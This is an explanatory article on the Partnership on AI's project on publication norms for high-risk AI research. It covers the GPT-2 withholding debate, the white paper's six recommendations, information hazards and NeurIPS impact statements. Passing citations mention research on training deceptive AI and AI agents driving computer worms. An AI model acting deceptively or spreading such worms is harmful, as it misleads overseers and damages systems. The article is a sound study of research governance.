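# The Partnership on AI's work on publishing high-risk AI research

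## How the project began and who took part

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups that develops recommended practices for artificial intelligence. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set it up in 2016, and by 2024 it had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries. It convenes people and publishes guidance but has no regulatory power. From 2019 to 2021 it ran a project on publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what research is published, when, to whom and with what accompanying information. The main product was a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which came out on 6 May 2021 with six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

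The subject was delicate for PAI, whose founding tenets committed it to open research. AI researchers share their work unusually freely. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, describes this openness as a deliberate creation of machine learning's early leaders, meant to let others evaluate each advance and to move the whole field forward. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite researchers' backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, and the growing number of conferences that demand code and data. But they add that few labs always publish enough for others to replicate their work easily.

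### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs in fairly coherent prose. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), came with a technical paper and a much smaller model, but the company withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

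OpenAI called its decision to hold back the model an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit who could do so at first and give the field time to talk. It expected AI researchers to need publication norms eventually, as biologists and computer security researchers already did.

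Many machine learning researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported complaints from academics who work on language that the model was only a bigger version of an earlier one and that the secrecy was a way of generating hype. The Next Web described how OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, a common practice, and how many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on launch day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that journalists had been able to try the full model while independent researchers could not, and that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. It also feared that private labs, which already have commercial reasons to keep data and code secret, would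 use OpenAI's decision to justify doing so.

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued for full release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that only restricted access protects people from destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them, so secrecy would prolong the danger. Stalin could erase rivals from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done far less damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang also thought that withholding code makes extraordinary results impossible to check, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed release date. A reply defending OpenAI, The Gradient's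 *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media has never been so easy to produce and that people have never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased. Looking back on 2019, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recalled that they appreciated the attempt to start setting norms for research that others could misuse, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The two camps were partly answering different questions. A researcher judging whether GPT-2 was dangerous could reasonably call the decision overblown, and a policy analyst thinking about whether the field would need a procedure for some later system could still welcome it.

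Howard was one of the few who tried to estimate the delay. He guessed that another organisation could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By that estimate, OpenAI had delayed an equivalent model by a couple of months. Howard thought some warning was valuable, and compared release without any to a "zero-day" attack, in which hackers exploit a software flaw before anyone can prepare. But he ended undecided, because a cost of $100,000 would exclude many of the small groups that might build defences without stopping a government that wanted to sway an election.

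### The dinner of March 2019

Within weeks PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner for members of the AI community to explore whether review before publication could work. In PAI's account of the evening, *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley name the GPT-2 decision as the inspiration, so OpenAI's influence on the start of the project is documented.

The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. The company had made an advance with possible malicious uses, and the panel had to decide whether to publish the research paper, code, training data and fully trained model. Different groups considered breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in conversation and reading comprehension. PAI's working group on the social and societal influences of AI later ran the same exercise.

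Participants spent much of the discussion on ordinary risk assessment, asking how likely and how serious the misuse would be, what resources it would take, whether anyone could separate the good uses from the bad, and what the world would lose by waiting. If other labs are close behind, a refusal to publish may delay a capability by only months or a few years, and several participants doubted that a large project would stay secret even that long, given the risk of leaks to the press. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggested treating a refusal to publish as a delay and asking what defences people could build in that time. Many participants would rather have stepped in much earlier, because a team that foresees serious harm while designing a project can still change or drop it, before it has spent the money and must decide whether to withhold the result.

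After the dinner, PAI surveyed 20 AI researchers. Some thought openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be appropriate and useful, and some thought researchers should share risky work within trusted groups. PAI said "significant groups" held each view but gave no figures, and it called the sample unscientific. Guests at a dinner co-hosted by OpenAI were also unlikely to be typical of the field.

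There was a consensus that if the AI community did decide to restrict openness, it should standardise the norms and the terms of review rather than leave each organisation to invent its own. Even someone opposed to all restrictions could accept this, because the agreement was conditional. It still gave PAI a role, since a coalition that includes most of the large companies might be able to set a common standard, which a company acting alone cannot do. Leibowicz and colleagues closed by saying that PAI would keep organising conversations and might write a longer document on possible practices.

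### From the dinner to the white paper

The project began before 2020, although it is usually dated 2020–2021. OpenAI says its research collaboration with PAI began in June 2019, with the aim of developing questions for scientists to ask before they publish and frameworks for making publication decisions. PAI mentioned two years of meetings in its May 2021 white paper, which is consistent with that start date.

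In November 2019, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in OpenAI's final report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that several PAI partners were trialling processes built on the project's work. Their examples were Salesforce's decision to publish its language model CTRL, and Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon's use of a PAI steering committee to design the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to detect manipulated video. The claim is in a footnote, comes from a participant in the project, and includes no detail about what Salesforce did differently as a result. The steering committee is the stronger example because PAI had a defined role in it.

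The Partnership on AI (PAI) then asked for outside opinion, posting draft resources and open questions on the project's web page. The questions included what other fields could teach AI and how to design a review process that researchers would not avoid. PAI also argued that organisations acting separately could undermine each other. For instance, a lab might delay a release to work on safeguards, while a competitor used the delay to launch a similar system without them. Or a team might hold back dangerous training data and have its paper rejected by a conference that requires authors to share data. PAI considered itself well placed to prevent such clashes.

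Partnership on AI's public feedback form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, listed 13 things PAI might do and invited people to rate each from actively harmful to actively useful. The options, none of which PAI endorsed in advance, ranged from case studies and workshops to lobbying for regulation of AI publication.

On 13 and 20 May 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, held workshops on PAI's questions. The resulting report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) made six proposals:

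- Create tools for publication decisions, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers rejected as too risky.
- Allow papers extra pages for negative results, which journals seldom print.
- Build a network of peers to judge the risks and benefits of AI models. The reviewers would imagine themselves in different social positions, an exercise borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls.
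- Require broader impact statements at all venues, as the machine learning conference NeurIPS had begun to do that year.
- Have researchers publish the results and social effects they expect before they start, much as many psychologists register their hypotheses in advance.
- Change peer review so that the requirements for publication rise with the risk of the work.

The institute warned that the statement in its fourth proposal would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived work if authors wrote it after finishing the research, only to avoid rejection.

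It is hard to say how much of this reached the white paper. PAI lists the Montreal workshop among the events that contributed to it, and the white paper, like the Montreal report, recommends that conferences and journals consider the consequences of research during peer review. But the white paper credits that idea to a 2018 proposal from the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. PAI also based the amount of discussion it expects from authors mainly on the size of a paper's contribution, whereas the Montreal group had based its requirements on risk. The Montreal report is best read as one of several inputs, along with small consultations and a workshop that PAI ran at NeurIPS in 2020 on the broader impacts of AI research.

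The meetings did not produce agreement. Some researchers told PAI that consequences were not their responsibility and that they should focus only on scientific progress. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Even those who shared the goal disagreed about how to weigh open inquiry against possible harm, as the dinner guests had in 2019. PAI decided that research was moving too fast to wait for a consensus, and offered the white paper as a first step that it expected to revise.

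### What PAI took from bird flu and chip flaws

PAI also studied how biologists and security researchers handle dangerous findings, with a case study from each field. The biological case was H5N1 bird flu. Scientists had altered the virus in the laboratory so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the animals that best mimic human influenza infection. Waters's *Bird Flu Debate Continues* reports that news of the work emerged in September 2011. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research that others could turn into a biological threat, asked the researchers behind two studies, and the journals about to publish them, to withhold crucial details, according to Infection Control Today's *Expert Says H5N1 Flu is Just as Dangerous as Feared, Requires Action* (2012). In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary two-month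 pause in such experiments, in a letter that *Science* and *Nature* published jointly, according to Richards's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. The board later reversed its advice after it received a revised manuscript.

PAI encouraged the AI community to explore whether it needed a similar advisory body, preferably before a disaster, since the US government had created the biosecurity board only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters. But the board's authority stops at the US border, while AI research is global. And because the board changed its mind, nobody found out whether the scientists and journals would have followed its original advice, so the episode is weak evidence that an advisory body can keep a risky paper out of print. On the project page, PAI also cited a journal's 2018 decision to publish a method for synthesising horsepox even though microbiologists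 feared that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

The case from computer security was Meltdown and Spectre, two processor design flaws that could expose protected data. Security researchers normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. SC Magazine reports that Google's security team co-discovered these flaws in June 2017 and that the news became public on 3 January 2018. A Google engineer told SearchSecurity that the chipmakers "owned the embargo", meaning they decided whom to tell before then. Red Hat, which maintains a widely used version of the Linux operating system, got official word only at the end of November. According to Digital Journal, the largest internet providers had at least 60 days to prepare, while smaller ones had no warning. It quotes Theo de Raadt, the head of another operating system project,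 calling this "selective disclosure".

Coordinated disclosure caused resentment even when everyone knew whose chips were at fault, and in AI there is often no company responsible for the flaw. PAI's example on the project page is a system that makes realistic fake video. It exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can patch. A researcher could warn the people who build detectors for fake video, but anyone can claim to be one of them, and checking those claims takes effort and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Asking around for the right person to tell may also give the secret away.

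The EFF had made a similar objection to OpenAI in February 2019, and had also pointed out that coordinated disclosure ends with publication, while OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. Leibowicz and colleagues accepted that the analogy was inexact but still found it useful for planning a delay, because it makes a lab ask how long a defence would take to build and whether a few central actors could put it in place. The analogy does seem useful for some of the scenarios from the dinner. For example, a lab whose model finds software bugs can report each one to whoever maintains the program, even though nobody is responsible for the bug-finding ability itself.

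### Who wrote and advised

Rosie Campbell of PAI led the project and the writing. Her colleague Madhulika Srikumar gave feedback and Hudson Hongo edited the text. The white paper thanks nine outsiders for significant contributions:

| Kind of institution | Contributors and their affiliations in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Companies | Ben Zevenbergen of Google; Grace Abuhamad of ServiceNow, a software company |
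| Universities | Joseph Lindley and Bran Knowles, both of Lancaster |
| Policy and research groups | Sara R. Jordan of the Future of Privacy Forum; Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology; Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project |
| Government | Emily Jarratt of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| Journals | Liesbeth Venema of *Nature Machine Intelligence* |

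Another 20 people gave feedback, including Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, Y-Lan Boureau of Facebook, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the Mozilla Foundation, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and several researchers from Oxford. OpenAI, whose decision had prompted the project, was therefore represented among the advisers but not the main contributors. The contributors and advisers came from companies, universities, advocacy groups and a journal, all based in North America or Europe.

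In October 2020, while the project was under way, the digital rights group Access Now resigned from PAI. It said that civil society's role there was shrinking and that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. Its complaint was about PAI as a whole, not its work on publication.

PAI stated in the white paper that it does not represent the views of any specific member, and that individual contributors do not necessarily speak for their employers. The acknowledgements name staff from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is evidence that those people helped, but not that their companies had agreed to follow the recommendations.

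## What the six recommendations ask for

The white paper is about downstream consequences, which the Partnership on AI (PAI) defined as the ultimate effects of research on society, usually through its application. PAI called the harmful ones "risks": accidents, unintended consequences, inappropriate applications, malicious use and other systemic harms. It distinguished these from research integrity, which means honest and reproducible reporting, and from research ethics, which concerns how scientists treat participants, personal data and the workers who label it. Authors had confused these ideas in 2020, when NeurIPS first required broader impact statements. The US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" to mean the benefits of research, so some authors wrote only about benefits, while others thought the conference wanted only harms.

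PAI focused on the point of publication, and counted preprints, blog posts and open-source code as publications. It addressed its recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals, because they are closest to the research and to peer review. They were also well represented among PAI's partners and had been the most active in its consultations. PAI left funders, product managers and policymakers for later versions. It also considered institutional review boards, the committees that protect human participants in US federally funded research. But much AI research is privately funded and outside their authority, and the boards generally look only at risks to participants, not to society.

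Some researchers had said that consequences were not their responsibility. PAI replied that governments and companies fund AI research because of its possible effects, so nobody can study AI as if it had none. PAI also argued that researchers know the limits and likely uses of their own methods better than anyone else. It cited *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, in which Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) agree that researchers have this technical knowledge but doubt that it is enough. They compare asking computer scientists to predict social effects with asking ethicists whether an algorithm is computationally feasible. PAI accepted that predicting indirect effects takes experts from many fields.

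The project began with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but five of the white paper's six recommendations involve no restriction on publication. PAI thinks the responsible choice for most research is to publish it as widely as possible, so that people can enjoy the benefits and find and fix the harms. It supports redacting papers or staging releases only "in rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication".

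PAI numbered the recommendations by audience. Recommendations 1 and 2 are for researchers, 3 and 4 are for research leaders, and 5 and 6 are for conferences and journals. During a research project, they would apply in a different order, starting with those for research leaders.

### While the research is under way

Recommendation 3 is for leaders to review possible consequences early, including when a team is forming its ideas. Many guests at PAI's 2019 dinner had pointed out that a team can still change its plans at that stage. PAI expected that if teams dealt with risks in advance, conferences and journals would rarely need to withhold a paper. PAI's cautionary examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company suspended within 24 hours of its 2016 release after users taught it abusive language, and an image dataset that MIT withdrew because its labels contained slurs.

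The review can be a formal approval process or a regular conversation. PAI suggested seminars in which some people invent ways to misuse the work and others invent defences. It also suggested adding a social scientist to the team and asking for the views of communities that the research might harm. PAI admitted that such a review would be less rigorous than an institutional review board, but thought it would be less burdensome and would give the field practice before anyone designed something stricter. Some companies already had internal reviews, but they published so few details that PAI often could not tell whether the reviews covered effects on society.

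PAI's example of risky work is research on video manipulation, which could help people make deepfakes (realistic fake footage of real people) without the subjects' consent. PAI used the example only for recommendation 1, but the other five also apply to it. Suppose a lab plans a better method for swapping faces in video. Under recommendation 3, the head of the lab would raise the danger of fake pornography before anyone wrote code. The team could then build in some of the safeguards that *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists, such as requiring the consent of the person impersonated, watermarking the output, and not trying to defeat detection software.

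Recommendation 4 is that leaders should commend people who identify negative consequences. Researchers have reasons to keep quiet because they may lose funding, face a public backlash, have a paper rejected on ethical grounds, or see a rival publish first while their own paper is stuck in review. In the face-swapping laboratory, a junior researcher who noticed that the new method also fools existing detectors should get credit. PAI said little about what form the credit should take, but Prunkl and colleagues propose prizes for good impact statements, similar to best-paper awards. They also note that companies have commercial and legal reasons to play down risks, which praise from a manager may not outweigh.

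Recommendation 2 is that researchers make discussing consequences a normal part of their work. PAI found that some were keen to discuss them, but that this wasn't normal practice at most institutions. It advised researchers to hold seminars on their own projects, ask supervisors and peers what consequences they foresee, and work with people from other disciplines. It hoped these conversations would suggest new research questions as well as safer methods. For instance, the face-swapping team might invite someone who builds deepfake detectors and end up with a second project on detection.

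### What authors should report

Under recommendation 1, PAI wants authors to report three things in every paper, even if the venue does not ask for them.

- **Contribution and motivation.** Authors should say whether the work is a small improvement or a new technique, and what it is for. Without a stated purpose, nobody can weigh the benefits against the risks. PAI did not require every project to have a socially useful application.
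- **Downstream consequences.** Authors need not find every possible harm. The aim is to build a habit, so that the field gradually gets better at prediction.
- **Computing power used.** Other scientists need this figure to reproduce the work, and it helps them estimate the environmental cost. It also indicates what resources someone else would need to train a similar model.

PAI considered this last use of the computing figure the most relevant to downstream consequences. A lone harasser could copy a method that needs only one gaming computer, but at first only large companies and governments could copy one that needs thousands of specialised chips. Howard's estimate of the cost of reproducing GPT-2 was this kind of calculation. Outsiders learn less from the figure if the laboratory also publishes its model weights, because then nobody has to repeat the training. Ovadya and Whittlestone list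 other barriers to misuse, including the difficulty of hiring skilled people and of fitting a new tool into a scam that criminals already run.

For research on video manipulation, PAI would ask authors to name a legitimate use, such as digital effects in films, discuss the possible harms, and point to defences such as algorithms that detect altered images. This was far from standard practice. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study of 100 machine learning papers, of which only two discussed potential harms, and notes that a face-swapping paper in the sample did not mention deepfakes.

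Recent papers come closer. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026), on swapping faces in live video, includes an ethics statement that lists film production as a use, lists impersonation and non-consensual content as dangers, and warns that efficient streaming may increase the risk. The ethics statement in *Adaptive Identity Anchoring* (2026) is more specific about what the work would add, saying that the proposed method would remove the over-smoothed look that often gives synthetic faces away. PAI wanted this sort of reflection, but it is not evidence of PAI's influence, since conferences had their own requirements. For example, *Seeing Speech* (2026), on facial animation, includes a completed NeurIPS checklist that mentions deepfakes and detection methods, and NeurIPS had announced its first such checklist in March 2021, before the white paper came out.

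### What conferences and journals should judge

Recommendation 5 is that peer reviewers should assess how well authors have engaged with the consequences of their work, which PAI compared to checking whether they have engaged with earlier literature. Reviewers would look at the breadth, depth and relevance of the discussion, and a poor one would count against the paper. Venues could ask for a separate statement or supplementary material, or let authors cover the subject in the main text. PAI focused on venues because publication brings researchers jobs, grants and prestige, so they will take publication requirements seriously. It also warned venues that their own reputations were at risk. In June 2020 a large group of researchers protested to Springer about a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper and had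 eventually rejected it.

Under Recommendation 6, a separate panel of experts from several disciplines would evaluate papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full. PAI argues that judging risks and finding ways to reduce them takes different skills from judging technical merit. The panel would first look for a way to publish a good paper in some form, perhaps by redacting details, staging the release or giving the code only to vetted people. Researchers sometimes choose such measures themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) withholds some operational details, and the researchers' university is setting up a process for qualified researchers to request access for defensive work.

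The white paper's central design choice is to have peer reviewers grade how well a paper discusses its risks, and a panel judge how dangerous the work is. If venues rejected papers because of the risks their authors described, authors would learn to describe fewer. PAI therefore cautioned panels against relying solely on the authors' account or assuming it was complete.

Two papers might present the same face-swapping method, one discussing non-consensual pornography at length and the other dismissing misuse in a sentence. Peer reviewers should give the first a better mark, but the panel should reach the same verdict on the danger of both, and might withhold the code for both.

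In practice, the protection for candid authors is incomplete. A paper can go to the panel only if someone notices that it is risky, and a reviewer who knows little about deepfakes may notice only because the authors said so. A less candid paper could therefore never reach the panel. PAI left it to the venues to decide who should flag papers and who should make the final decision, because venues differ so much.

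### Should small advances need less reflection?

PAI proposed a rule of thumb that the amount of original reflection should be proportional to a paper's contribution. A small advance may need only a short statement citing someone else's fuller discussion, while a breakthrough or a novel application needs more. Otherwise every paper on facial recognition would repeat the same paragraph about surveillance. PAI wanted authors to concentrate on the capability their own work adds. It also mentioned other factors, especially how close the work is to a high-stakes application, but considered contribution one of the most important.

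However, a paper that only makes face swapping cheaper might count as incremental and still put the technique within reach of many more abusers. PAI conceded in a footnote that an incremental improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point into widespread use. It said the separate panel should handle such cases, because the panel can delay or withhold the paper, while making authors list well-known harms again achieves little. It made an exception for work that makes a technology vastly more scalable, where it wanted authors to reflect on the effects of that change.

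The history of deepfake images shows why this exception matters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable variants of image generators built to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women. People made most of them with low-rank adaptation, a general technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added numbers. It needs as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful consumer computer. A technique like this has many harmless uses, so its inventors and a reviewer deciding whether to alert the panel could easily miss how it would help people make deepfakes.

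The rule also makes it easy for a field to overlook gradual change. Ovadya and Whittlestone had already described a "slow drip problem", in which research advances so gradually that nobody can say where it becomes dangerous, and a "composition problem", in which two harmless pieces of work become harmful when combined. PAI cited their paper for its ways of reducing risk but did not discuss either problem. If each author writes only about a small step and cites earlier papers for the rest, the total risk may go unassessed.

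The same difficulty has since come up with the release of AI models. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small additional risks can add up to a large one unless companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. A panel under recommendation 6 would need such a limit to stop a gradual build-up, but PAI did not propose one. Proportional scrutiny is still in use, however. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive testing for models with downloadable weights that exceed the best closed models, and recommends lighter measures for those well below them.

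PAI also admitted that authors might understate their contribution to avoid the extra work, and offered no specific remedy. This seems the less serious problem, because reviewers usually reward novelty and significance. An author who plays down a breakthrough to avoid writing a few paragraphs risks rejection.

### Other risks that PAI conceded

PAI devoted a whole section of the white paper to ways its recommendations could go wrong.

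| Risk | How it could arise | PAI's remedy, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Authors lose research time before deadlines, and overstretched reviewers get more work | A database of experts who could help with reviews |
| Box-ticking and resentment | Reviews are slow, guidance is poor, decisions look arbitrary, or senior leaders show no support | Guidance and example statements for authors and reviewers |
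| False security | People believe they have found every risk and have missed a serious one | Continuing reflection instead of a single check |
| A roadmap for attackers | A published discussion of misuse gives someone ideas | Full disclosure to reviewers, with parts redacted before publication |
| Curbs on inquiry | Researchers avoid basic work with no obvious benefit, or venues reject harmless papers | Restrictions only in rare cases, with continual reassessment of the trade-off |
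| Subjectivity | People from different cultures weigh the same effects differently, and some struggle to explain their views in English | Discussion at conferences, more varied formats such as stories, and human rights law as a common reference |

Guidance meant to prevent box-ticking is hard to get right. Prunkl and colleagues also support example statements, but warn that overly prescriptive guidance produces boilerplate, while too little guidance produces poor statements. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by members of the PAI project and others, suggested that venues could begin with voluntary reviews, which give authors less reason to game the process. Even authors who sincerely acknowledge a risk may not act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents for hacking and found that 31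 acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only seven of those took concrete countermeasures.

The roadmap problem is an example of an information hazard. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and he distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because an attacker has many options and an expert can point to the best ones. PAI's remedy of redaction works best for details. It may be less effective against an attention hazard, since Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at secrecy can suggest to an adversary that the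 hidden idea is valuable.

For face swapping, a general warning about non-consensual deepfakes would tell attackers little, because the misuse is already well known. Instructions for defeating a particular detector would be more dangerous and are easier to redact. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that keeping quiet also has a downside, because public concern may persuade technology platforms to build defences. Bostrom likewise thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because the information does more good than harm.

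### What PAI left for others to build

Several of the recommendations rely on things that did not exist in 2021. The most important was an agreed way to decide which research is risky. PAI suggested risk levels similar to those in biology, where laboratories handle the most dangerous microbes under the strictest procedures. It listed some features that might place AI research at a higher level:

- It makes certain activities vastly more scalable.
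- It involves vulnerable communities or protected characteristics.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious area.
- It departs radically from common machine learning designs.
- It enables the impersonation of humans or human capabilities.
- Its applications could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or damage institutions.

Face swapping clearly meets the fifth criterion and arguably others. But PAI did not say how many levels there should be, how to combine the criteria, or what each level would require. In biology, bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention define the levels, and AI had no equivalent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further in one narrow area and proposes graded levels for research on deceptive AI systems. At its "high risk" level, researchers would have to develop detection methods alongside the deception and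 obtain an external review before publication.

PAI also proposed a database of AI researchers, ethicists and other experts who could advise teams early on and serve as reviewers later. It did not solve the problem of how to pay these experts. Academics often review papers as part of their jobs, but a community advocate or independent specialist may have no employer to pay for their time. PAI also did not design the advisory body it had suggested after studying the bird flu case.

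The difference between academic and corporate norms also remained unsettled. A company may withhold code because it is dangerous or because it is valuable, and outsiders can rarely tell which, as the EFF had feared with GPT-2. PAI suggested that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any edits their employers made to a paper, though it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

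Finally, PAI did not write rules for deploying products, though it recognised that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and releasing a product. It pointed to aviation, which has established safety standards and ways of holding companies accountable, and encouraged AI companies to develop and test common procedures with the wider community. The unclear line has since become a legal problem in Europe. According to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), researchers who publish their work, particularly models and systems, may lose the research exemptions in the European Union's AI law.

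## How reviews of consequences have worked in practice

Well before PAI's white paper came out, most machine learning researchers who answered a survey said they supported some kind of review before publication. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran the survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that companies, governments and universities should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing.

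Each respondent also said how openly researchers should share three parts of their work, drawn from a list of seven. Of those asked about each part, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents wanted to encourage the sharing of models, code and data without requiring it. OpenAI had published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the full model, so it had followed the strong norm of describing methods but not the weaker norm of sharing models.

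The survey by Zhang and colleagues is far better evidence than PAI's own survey of 20 researchers after its 2019 dinner. Respondents were more often academics and had less-cited work than non-respondents, but Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias. A bigger limitation is that respondents were judging an idea, because NeurIPS had not yet required anything of the kind. The question was also about holding discussions, which is easier to support than giving someone the power to block a paper. Respondents had fairly high trust in PAI to shape AI in the public interest, giving it an average of 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly above the United Nations and slightly below the European Union.

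### The NeurIPS experiment of 2020

NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements and ethics reviews in 2020, a year before the white paper. Its experience is evidence of how the kind of measure PAI recommended works in practice, but the recommendations cannot have caused it. The conference received over 9,400 full papers that year. In its *Call For Papers* (2020), NeurIPS told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes in a section that did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers could flag a paper's ethical problems for a separate group of ethics reviewers.

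The 2020 NeurIPS call for papers allowed the conference to reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Later accounts disagree about whether such rejections were possible that year, and Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) say in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that they became possible only in 2021. The confusion probably comes from the advice to authors, in which NeurIPS (2020) promised not to reject any paper solely because of its broader impact section. That promise still allowed the conference to reject a paper for harmful methods, applications or data.

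The conference's programme chairs reported that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four because of ethical considerations and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes the chairs' account and objects that outsiders could not see the criteria. They therefore could not tell whether the rejected authors had broken professional ethics or the reviewers had disliked the papers' questions or results.

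### What authors wrote

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers online, 74% of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and about 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than three quarters believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and 92% said examples would have helped. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," but others found the exercise valuable because it made them think about the effects of their work.

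Abuhamad and Rheault recruited respondents through social media, email lists and chat groups, and did not check whether they resembled NeurIPS authors in general. The two-hour figure also covers only the time spent writing the statement. A team could have discussed the risks for months beforehand, though the tone of the replies suggests that few had.

Two groups studied the statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 statements, chosen at random from the conference's 1,899 papers, and sorted their contents into themes. They stopped reading when further statements added little new. Some statements included detailed case studies, such as the use of an algorithm in parole decisions. Others named a broad area, such as psychology, without explaining how the work would affect it, or discussed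 only technical consequences, such as a more robust system. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19% and the environment in 10%.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, covered all 1,898 papers that remained in the proceedings, mostly by counting words:

- The average statement had 169 words, about a paragraph. The shortest said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.
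- About 10% of papers effectively opted out, as NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical or general work. The rate was 25% in theory and 2% in applications.
- Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times.
- The word "privacy" appeared 403 times in total, and "malicious" 113 times.

The last figure suggests that deliberate misuse, the worry that started PAI's project, was a minor theme, though word counts are a crude measure. An author can describe misuse without using the word "malicious", or mention a medical application as an obvious benefit without calling it "positive".

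None of these studies can show whether the requirement changed any research, because they cannot compare what researchers did with what they would have done without it. The two content analyses also cover only accepted papers. Ashurst and colleagues listed several possible causes of the poor statements, including thin guidance, the difficulty of the task, the time it took, and institutional and social pressures that may lead researchers to dwell on minor risks. They also noted that researchers had little incentive to engage deeply and that NeurIPS set no standard of quality. PAI later recommended that a poor discussion count against a paper, which would have strengthened the incentive, whereas NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers for that reason alone.

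### The checklist of 2021

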